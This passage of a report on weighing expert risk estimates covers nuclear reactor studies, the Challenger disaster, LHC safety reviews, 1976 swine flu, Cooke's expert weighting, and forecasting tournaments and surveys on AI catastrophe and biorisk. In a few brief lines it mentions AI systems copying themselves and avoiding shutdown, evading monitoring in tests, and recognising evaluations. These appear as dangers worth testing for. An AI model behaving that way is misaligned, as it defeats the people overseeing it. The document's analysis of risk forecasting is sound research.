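| Large release of radiation | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.15 | 2 to 4 | 0.5–1% |

The observed numbers depend on whether Fukushima counts as one event or three. Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few accidents. Chernobyl also had a design that Rasmussen never studied. Excluding Chernobyl, if the predictions were right, there would be a 26–44% chance of at least two core-damage events and a 10–14% chance of at least one large release, so neither outcome would discredit the predictions.

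To get a larger sample, Sornette and colleagues used a list of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. Losses followed a power law, in which an event ten times as costly was about a fifth as frequent. The risk curve from Rasmussen's era dropped much faster as losses grew, and it underestimated the frequency of events costing over $1 billion about a hundredfold. After Chernobyl the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70%, but the share that became very costly didn't change detectably. The comparison is rough, since the list covers many kinds of nuclear facility and comes largely from press and historical archives. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), which Sornette also co-wrote, reports that other studies have almost universally found that such methods dramatically underestimate the risk.

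Part of the explanation may be how analysts multiply probabilities. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) describes the usual calculation as the rate of initiating events times the chance that the reactor's protections are unavailable. Analysts use the long-run average for that chance, which assumes that protections are no more likely to be unavailable during an emergency than at any other time. At Fukushima, emergency power survived the earthquake but failed when the tsunami arrived. Sornette and colleagues add that standard methods treat each reactor as a single unit in an ideal environment, and so miss disasters that strike several reactors at once.

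Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's panel and later directed the NRC's research, was more favourable. In a 2015 lecture that Bartel quotes, he said that the Rasmussen report had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". However, he was judging the analysis of American plants, while the larger discrepancies come from the worldwide record, and he had worked for the agency that published the report. Both sides agree that the method is good at finding weak points. After the Lewis review, the NRC told its staff they could use the report's numbers to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

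### Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. NASA managers told the commission investigating the accident that they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. At that rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 270 years and expect to lose one. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked NASA's engineers for their own estimates, which were about one in 100.

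Engineers had also given a specific warning. As Price recounts, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, predicted in a memo six months before the Challenger launch that a failure could kill people. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and four colleagues concluded that launching would be too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed and formally recommended a delay. One NASA official replied that he was "appalled", and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

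The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, so the overall rate was one loss in about 68 flights. The *Challenger* disaster may have influenced the engineers' estimates, which Feynman collected afterwards, so the fairest test uses only the 110 flights that followed it. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was 67% at the engineers' rate and 0.11% at the managers' rate. *Columbia*'s loss favours the engineers' estimate over the managers' by about 600 to 1, even though NASA had redesigned the boosters after *Challenger*, which should have made the later flights safer.

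An official could have distrusted the managers' figure without knowing any of this. In 1986 the Shuttle had flown only two dozen times, so its record could not support a rate anywhere near one in 100,000. The managers needed a detailed argument for such a low figure, which the people who knew the hardware best didn't believe. Even a low average risk would not have answered Boisjoly's objection to the launch, which was that the cold that morning made it unusually dangerous.

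### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European laboratory that operates the LHC, changed its safety argument several times but kept the same conclusion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017), a legal scholar's study of how courts could handle such risks, traces the changes. In 1999, during the dispute over RHIC, a smaller American collider, physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC, then under construction, might produce one if space has extra dimensions.

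A CERN group concluded in 2003 that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless because they would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, which nobody had confirmed by experiment. The next year, a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it. CERN stopped relying on evaporation and commissioned new work, which the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano completed in 2008. They argued that black holes would grow too slowly to be dangerous in some scenarios, and that observations of certain white dwarf stars ruled out the other scenarios. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed this, and Giddings and Mangano had answered only some of his points when the collider was due to start.

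The five members of the group that assessed the collider's safety for CERN in 2008, including Mangano, all worked in CERN's theory division. Giddings was not an employee, but he already had approval for a visiting position there. Outsiders were hard to find because, by CERN's account, half the world's particle physicists do research there. In 2010 John Ellis, another member of the group, told *Physics World* that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion".

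To Johnson, this seems to confirm that the reviewers were working towards a fixed result. In the fuller quotation, Ellis explains that every new fear has the same answer, which is that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions, and that the community has a right to expect CERN to demonstrate its safety arguments. He may have been biased, or he may have had one argument so strong that the others hardly mattered to him. Either way, a reader should weigh the cosmic-ray argument itself and ignore how many reviews have endorsed it, because a review adds no evidence if its conclusion was settled in advance.

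The public statements also grew more confident than the analysis. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee called the group's report "proof". CERN's chief scientist told *The New Yorker* that staff had instructions to say the probability was zero. Ellis agreed with a colleague who praised him for avoiding the word "probability", since critics could multiply even a tiny probability by the loss of the whole planet.

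Physicists and engineers at the LHC sometimes missed simple errors. In 2007 one of its magnets exploded during a test, and the director of the laboratory that had built it said four engineering reviews had overlooked a "very simple balance of forces". The next year, shortly after the LHC started up, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units. Both accidents are reasons to doubt that careful expert review catches every mistake, although neither has any bearing on black holes.

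The LHC has since run for years and damaged only its own equipment, but this is weak evidence that it is safe. By the calculation used for reactors, ten years without a disaster would rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%. Even that overstates the evidence, because nobody would be alive to record a disaster that killed everyone. A disaster might also be slow to appear: in Giddings and Mangano's analysis, a stable black hole might need 300,000 years to consume the Earth if there is one extra dimension. The case for the LHC's safety still depends almost entirely on theory and on evidence from cosmic rays and stars, as it did in 2008.

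### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976, an army recruit died of influenza at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Laboratory tests identified a swine virus that resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it. David Sencer, the head of the federal Center for Disease Control, thought a widespread outbreak was a strong possibility the following winter and recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March.

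Nobody had found an outbreak beyond the base, and some experts preferred to make the vaccine and store it until the virus spread. The government went ahead in October and vaccinated more than 40 million people in ten weeks. It stopped in December after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 400 cases. The pandemic never came, and Sencer lost his job.

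Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a public health researcher, examined the decision for the US health secretary and reported in 1978. They found that specialists had been overconfident in theories based on meagre evidence, and that health officials had pressed their political superiors to do what the officials thought right. They also criticised the government for committing itself to mass vaccination when it needed only to order the vaccine at that stage, and for not deciding what evidence would make it reconsider.

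The warning may have been reasonable even though no pandemic followed. Suppose there was a 1% chance of a pandemic that would have killed 200,000 Americans, and vaccination would have saved half of them. The programme would then have saved 1,000 lives on average, which many people would accept in exchange for 400 cases of a disorder from which most patients recover. It would still have looked like a mistake afterwards 99 times out of 100. But a stockpile might have saved many of the same lives without exposing anyone to the vaccine until the virus spread, although influenza might then have spread faster than people could be vaccinated.

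An official warned about an AI model can make the same distinction. She can have a restriction drafted and testers ready without imposing the restriction, provided she could impose it quickly enough. She can also ask the people who warned her what they would expect to see in the next three months if they were wrong.

### Johnson's tests for courts

A judge who must rule on an experiment like the LHC can't settle the physics. In an earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson says that the most relevant evidence lies inside a black hole, where nobody can observe it. He gives three reasons why judges can't simply adopt the experts' estimate. The only qualified experts may be involved in the experiment, the answer may depend on physics the experiment is meant to discover, and, as Ord and colleagues argued, a very low estimate leaves out the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

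Johnson proposes that courts instead examine the analysts and the form of their argument. Courts would look at the analysts' organisation, the norms of their community, who has power over whom, and whether anyone's career depends on the answer. They would also consider how complicated the safety argument is, because a long argument contains many choices of data and assumptions that bias could affect, whereas no amount of bias would make someone believe that 2 + 2 = 5. He thinks a court applying these tests would have grounds to be sceptical of CERN's assessment.

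He also suggests comparing what experts say about their own project with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall called the risk from the LHC "essentially nonexistent" and thought people could safely rely on experts to assess it. Writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest, and that people must consider unlikely events when the harm could be great. Randall acknowledged the tension between these views and didn't know how to resolve it.

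She could have answered that the two subjects differ, because physicists can test their theories against billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, while financial models had only a few decades of data from markets that kept changing. The comparison is most useful when an expert applies different standards to similar evidence. For example, if an AI company dismisses a rival's clean test results because the rival's model may have recognised the tests, the company should explain why its own results don't have the same problem.

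Johnson's tests would have raised doubts about the Rasmussen report, because the AEC promoted nuclear power and outsiders could barely follow the calculations. They would also have counted against the Shuttle managers, who had a launch schedule to keep. They work less well for swine flu, where the argument was simply that the virus resembled that of 1918 and had spread among soldiers, so a test for complexity would have found little wrong. They would have cast doubt on the LHC safety analysis too, although the LHC has done no known harm. An analysis that fails the tests needs an outside check, but its conclusion may still be true.

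They would also be unfair if courts applied them only to the defence, since a plaintiff's expert may have a reputation to build. In a small field, almost everyone who understands the subject may have a stake in it. A court that excluded them all would have almost nobody left to explain the evidence, so it would do better to hear experts with opposing interests.

### Why cases cannot give a failure rate

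Investigators study disasters closely, so well-known cases are good evidence of how an analysis can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Suppose ten of 1,000 risk assessments are badly wrong. If historians write about nine of those ten but only ten of the 990 sound ones, nearly half of the cases they write about will be failures, although the true rate is 1%. A false alarm that causes a scandal is also more memorable than a correct warning that people heeded, because heeding the warning prevented the disaster.

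Boisjoly's warning is famous because the Shuttle exploded. To judge how far to trust such warnings, we would also need to know how often engineers objected to launches that went well. An objection raised only once in 25 launches would have been a very strong signal, but if engineers objected before every launch, NASA could have learned nothing about the *Challenger* flight in particular from their objection to it.

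The reactor and Shuttle records are more informative than most because they include the uneventful years and flights. But they are records of how often machines failed, and there are only one or two analyses to compare with those failure rates. To find out how often AI risk reports are wrong, someone would have to list every report when its developer publishes it, before anyone knows which models will cause harm.

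## Tests of forecasting accuracy

Since the 1980s, researchers have recorded experts' forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes and scored the forecasts afterwards. They can measure how often experts are wrong because their records include correct and forgettable forecasts as well as famous mistakes.

### Political experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that their forecasts were, on average, about as accurate as giving every possible outcome the same probability. They were less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. People forecasting in their own speciality were hardly more accurate than well-informed outsiders.

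Some people can forecast more accurately. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament on geopolitical and economic questions. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) reports that Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers and won easily, beating even the agency's analysts. They called the most accurate 2% of their volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), the superforecasters' combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146, about a quarter lower than the 0.195 of regular forecasters (lower is better).

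Some people reach the top 2% of forecasters partly by luck, so the fair test of superforecasters is their accuracy on later questions. The questions also had clear answers and short deadlines, which the questions behind real decisions often lack.

### Cooke's weighting rule

Tetlock and Mellers selected people by their record of forecasting world events. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, had already developed a way to test experts on questions from their own field. Analysts have used it in studies of nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

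An analyst asks each expert about the unknown quantities the study needs and about perhaps ten "seed" quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives three figures, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures divide the possible values into four bins, to which she assigns probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

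Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the rule that turns these answers into weights. Let N be the number of seed questions, p the stated probability of each bin and s the share of true values that landed in it. The analyst calculates

T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

which is zero if the shares match the stated probabilities exactly, and grows as they diverge. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. (Analysts read it from a standard distribution, chi-squared with three degrees of freedom.)

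The informativeness score I rewards narrow ranges. If r is the fraction of a question's possible range that a bin covers, then

I = the average over the questions of the sum over the bins of p × ln(p/r)

An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or is zero if C falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the panel's combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

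Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions about quantities between 0 and 100. For simplicity, each expert repeats their own three figures for every question. The true values are 15, 25, 35, 46, 48, 52, 54, 65, 75 and 85. The table shows the experts' weights before any cut-off is applied.

| Expert | Figures given | True values in each bin | C | I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 88.9% |
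| Eli | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 1.5% |
| Fay | 10, 50, 90 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 9.6% |

Eli sounds the most knowledgeable, but six of the ten true values fell outside the ranges he expected to contain 90% of them. Fay is reasonably well calibrated, but her ranges are too wide to be much use. Any cut-off between 0.002 and 0.55 would remove Eli. If the analyst gave all three equal weight, Eli would have as much influence as Dana.

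Overconfidence like Eli's is common. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies that used the method were statistically accurate.

### How well Cooke's method works

Most of the quantities these studies estimate are never observed, so researchers validate the method on the seed questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the other 20%, averaging the results over every possible 80/20 split. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and Cooke's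 weights won in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 42 or more wins would be about one in 5.6 million.

The advantage of Cooke's weights came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, they produced a slightly worse average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54) but much more informative forecasts.

Cooke and colleagues also found that asking experts for ranges gives better single estimates. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but their middle figures averaged 533. The middle of their combined distribution was close to 200 with either set of weights. Across all the studies, averaging the middle figures produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as using the middle of the combined distribution with Cooke's weights.

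Cooke co-wrote both validations of his own method, and other researchers have found weaker results. In an early check by Robert Clemen, Cooke's weights performed better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke argue that Clemen's way of leaving out one question at a time was biased against those weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an earlier comparison by Cooke for scoring the forecasts on the same questions that had set the weights, a mistake the later validations avoid.

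Calleo points out that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are unrelated, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. One surprise, such as an oil shock, can put many true values on the same side of an expert's estimates and make a well-calibrated expert look poorly calibrated. In his simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 related questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Seed questions about AI would often have this problem, because one unexpectedly capable model can make an expert's forecasts wrong on many of them at once.

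An agency could still use the method to choose a panel on AI risk. It might ask candidates how many security incidents developers will report next quarter, or how the next model will score on an outside test. The answers would expose people like Eli within months, but they would not show whether Dana's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was any good, because seed questions test an expert only on the kind of quantity they cover.

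### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, tested forecasters on catastrophic risk in a persuasion tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged the teams so that the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, they let participants read another team's summary of the arguments before making their final forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

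The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. The idea is that if everyone works hard on a question, their answers will tend towards the truth, so the best way to predict those answers is to work out the truth.

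Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the top fifth on reciprocal scoring | 3% | 0.24% |
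| Superforecasters in the top fifth on reciprocal scoring | 1.82% | 0.088% |

The best predictors of other people's views were less worried about AI, but this is a weak reason to prefer the lower estimates. Only five AI experts scored in the top fifth. The superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting experts' views. They scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts together. Reciprocal scoring also can't correct an error that everyone shares. If every participant overestimated a risk tenfold, the highest scores would go to whoever best predicted the inflated figure.

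Narayanan and Kapoor add that the theory assumes effort brings participants closer to the truth, which can happen only if there is evidence for them to find. It also assumes that participants have no easier way to predict each other, but future participants can now start from the published medians.

The two groups hardly converged. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others would be about the long run. They think this is consistent with people seeking confirmation of their views when there is little risk of embarrassment. The most worried people may instead expect AI to become dangerous only when it far surpasses humans, and so expect the next few years to look normal, but that doesn't explain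 why they misjudged other people's views.

The format may have contributed. In the discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, former participants describe slow comment threads and feedback that arrived after they had forgotten the subject. One commenter cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who finished may not have been typical of those who started.

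### Why the two sides still disagreed

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive version as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts concerned about it. The funder's staff and the effective altruism community, which takes such risks seriously, suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

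The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but part of that drop was a response to growing government and public attention to AI, not to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which the Forecasting Research Institute considered moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not explain their disagreement.

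The organisers also asked both groups to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Most of the commonly discussed topics, including AI's near-term economic effects, were expected to narrow it less.

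The two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after powerful AI was developed. Both put the chance of developing it by 2100 at about 90%, with "powerful" meaning better than people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

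The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group began with the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. An official who waits for the two sides to agree may therefore wait for decades. She can still use the cruxes to choose which tests to fund, because the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views.

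### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. The four main AI questions were about a set of competition mathematics problems (MATH), a multiple-choice exam on many subjects (MMLU), a reading test with long passages (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

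| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four may reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. Treating them as one outcome and using the average probabilities favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

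The experts had no such advantage across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. For example, the median expert expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

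Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. An official who receives a forecast of AI progress should therefore compare it with an extension of the current trend and ask the forecaster to explain any difference.

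The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero. The institute had hoped that accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to believe. A weak link may still exist, because chance alone can produce correlations of about 0.15 in either direction with 169 people, and 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. But the results give no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried participants more.

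The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and their own answers suggest how much correcting that error would raise their risk estimates. In a survey after the tournament, Hadshar reports, 78 superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, rising to 1% if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. Under the same condition, the estimate of the AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. Knowing that such AI was coming would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place, with the experts' estimate still six times higher.

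### Forecasts of biological risk

The institute also asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how AI might help someone cause an epidemic (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, July 2025). The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

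Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. By then, an official planning around the 0.3% figure would have been using a number that was five times too low by the experts' own reasoning.

Their reasoning may also have been wrong. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

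| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the novices with and without AI was not statistically significant. Forecasters had earlier underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. The superforecasters came closest this time and the virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

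Before learning the results, these forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, although AI had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. They were a different group from the one that predicted the increase, and they considered a slightly broader range of outbreaks. Their answer is still a reason for caution about conditional forecasts, because people may not revise their estimates as much as experts predict when the condition comes true.

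### Can anyone detect an exaggerated tail risk?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't help with tail risks, the risks of rare and extreme events. They claim that nobody could tell from a forecaster's scores whether she consistently overestimates such risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need to answer about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

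A footnote explains the calculation. Call G's floor ε, so that ε is 0.01. When an event's true probability p is below ε, G's expected logarithmic score is worse than F's by

p × ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

which averages about ε/4, or 0.0025, over those events. Only 1% of all events are that rare, so the average gap over all questions is ε²/4, or 0.000025. Meanwhile the scores themselves vary a great deal from question to question, with a variance of about 0.1. For the gap to stand out from that noise, the number of questions must be of the order of 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million. Under the Brier score the gap is smaller still, and the number is of the order of 1/ε⁶.

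These figures are so large because F and G answer different questions, so F might lose simply by getting a less predictable set. If they answer the same questions, one can subtract G's score from F's on each question. The difference is exactly zero on the 99% of questions where they agree, and most of the noise disappears. The variance of the difference is about ε²/4, the same as its average. F has a 95% chance of finishing ahead when the average is 1.645 times its standard error, so

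n = 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 10.8/ε²

or about 100,000 questions. The same method gives about 80,000 under the Brier score instead of a trillion.

Most of those questions are still wasted, because F and G disagree only about rare events. If every event on the list has a true probability below 1%, the average difference and its variance are both about ε/4, and

n = 10.8/ε

or about 1,100 questions. (This treats the total score as normally distributed. Only five or six of the 1,100 events would happen, and allowing for the resulting skew raises the number to about 1,400.)

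G's error is also mild. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, an error that is easier to detect. If she gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and her forecasts are right, the chance that none happens is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The number of events needed grows as the stated probability shrinks, so detecting the error of someone who says 0.01% would take about 30,000 events.

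An agency could run such a test by asking forecasters whether each of 1,400 dams, banks or chemical plants will have a serious accident this year, as long as no single storm or financial crisis could affect many of them at once. The agency would have to word the questions carefully. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds gave risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, according to a comment on the institute's announcement. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants.

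Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates. They think an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that then happens. But as they note in another footnote, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average of her range. If she thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, she should report about 0.5%. That is far above the lower figure, but it is also the right number to use when comparing a measure's cost with the loss it would prevent.

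Exaggerated tail risks are detectable when the events are numerous, but there are no 300 separate worlds in which to count AI catastrophes.

### Would the skill carry over?

A forecaster who passed the test with dams would have shown that she doesn't habitually exaggerate small risks. To rely on her estimate for AI, an official would also have to assume that the same skill applies to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare her to an excellent election forecaster, whose record would persuade nobody if she announced, without giving any evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

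Narayanan and Kapoor's underlying objection is that AI risk has no reference class, the forecasters' term for a set of similar past cases. Tetlock has argued that even events that look unique belong to some class. A Greek exit from the euro, for instance, would have resembled other failed negotiations or other withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

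This seems too strong, because accident records do contain information about how organisations respond to warnings, which is part of the question. But people who choose different reference classes will reach very different estimates, as the sceptics and the concerned group did. A forecasting record on other questions can't show which class is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that anyone who trusts the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because research has found that domain experts are less accurate. They wrote before the 2025 results. On those 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. They did better than the experts at predicting the laboratory trial. The superforecasters' earlier record also comes mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics.

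More forecasts will resolve in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The outcome will be further evidence about which group better understands the speed of AI progress.

An official will learn little from tests of forecasting accuracy about how well experts can predict what happens once powerful AI exists. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides gave about the same probability of powerful AI by 2100, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170. The difference must come mostly from what they expect to happen after such AI is built, including whether it will have dangerous goals and whether people will respond in time. Neither side has a record of successful forecasts on these questions.

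An agency could test its panel with seed questions more closely related to catastrophic risk, such as how often new models will evade a monitoring system in an outside test, or how many weeks a developer will take to repair a serious fault. A forecaster who answered such questions well for several years would have shown that she understood how safeguards fail. Officials would still have to judge how likely those failures are to lead to a catastrophe.

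## Surveys of AI experts and the biases of those who answer

The forecasting tests gave an official no reason to prefer worried forecasters to unworried ones. She could instead ask many experts and plan around the typical answer. Several surveys have collected such answers, but most of the invited experts did not reply, and the numbers depend heavily on the question asked.

### What the surveys asked

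AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, analysed the 2,778 replies. One question, which set no end date, asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which later put a similar question to an audience at Harvard.

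AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% until just over half of them say 10% or more, and then jump to 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the version. Opinion therefore probably changed less than the doubling suggests.

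The survey can also support opposite headlines. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones if machines became better than people at every task. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the reasons behind such answers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied, rating their agreement with nine statements. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

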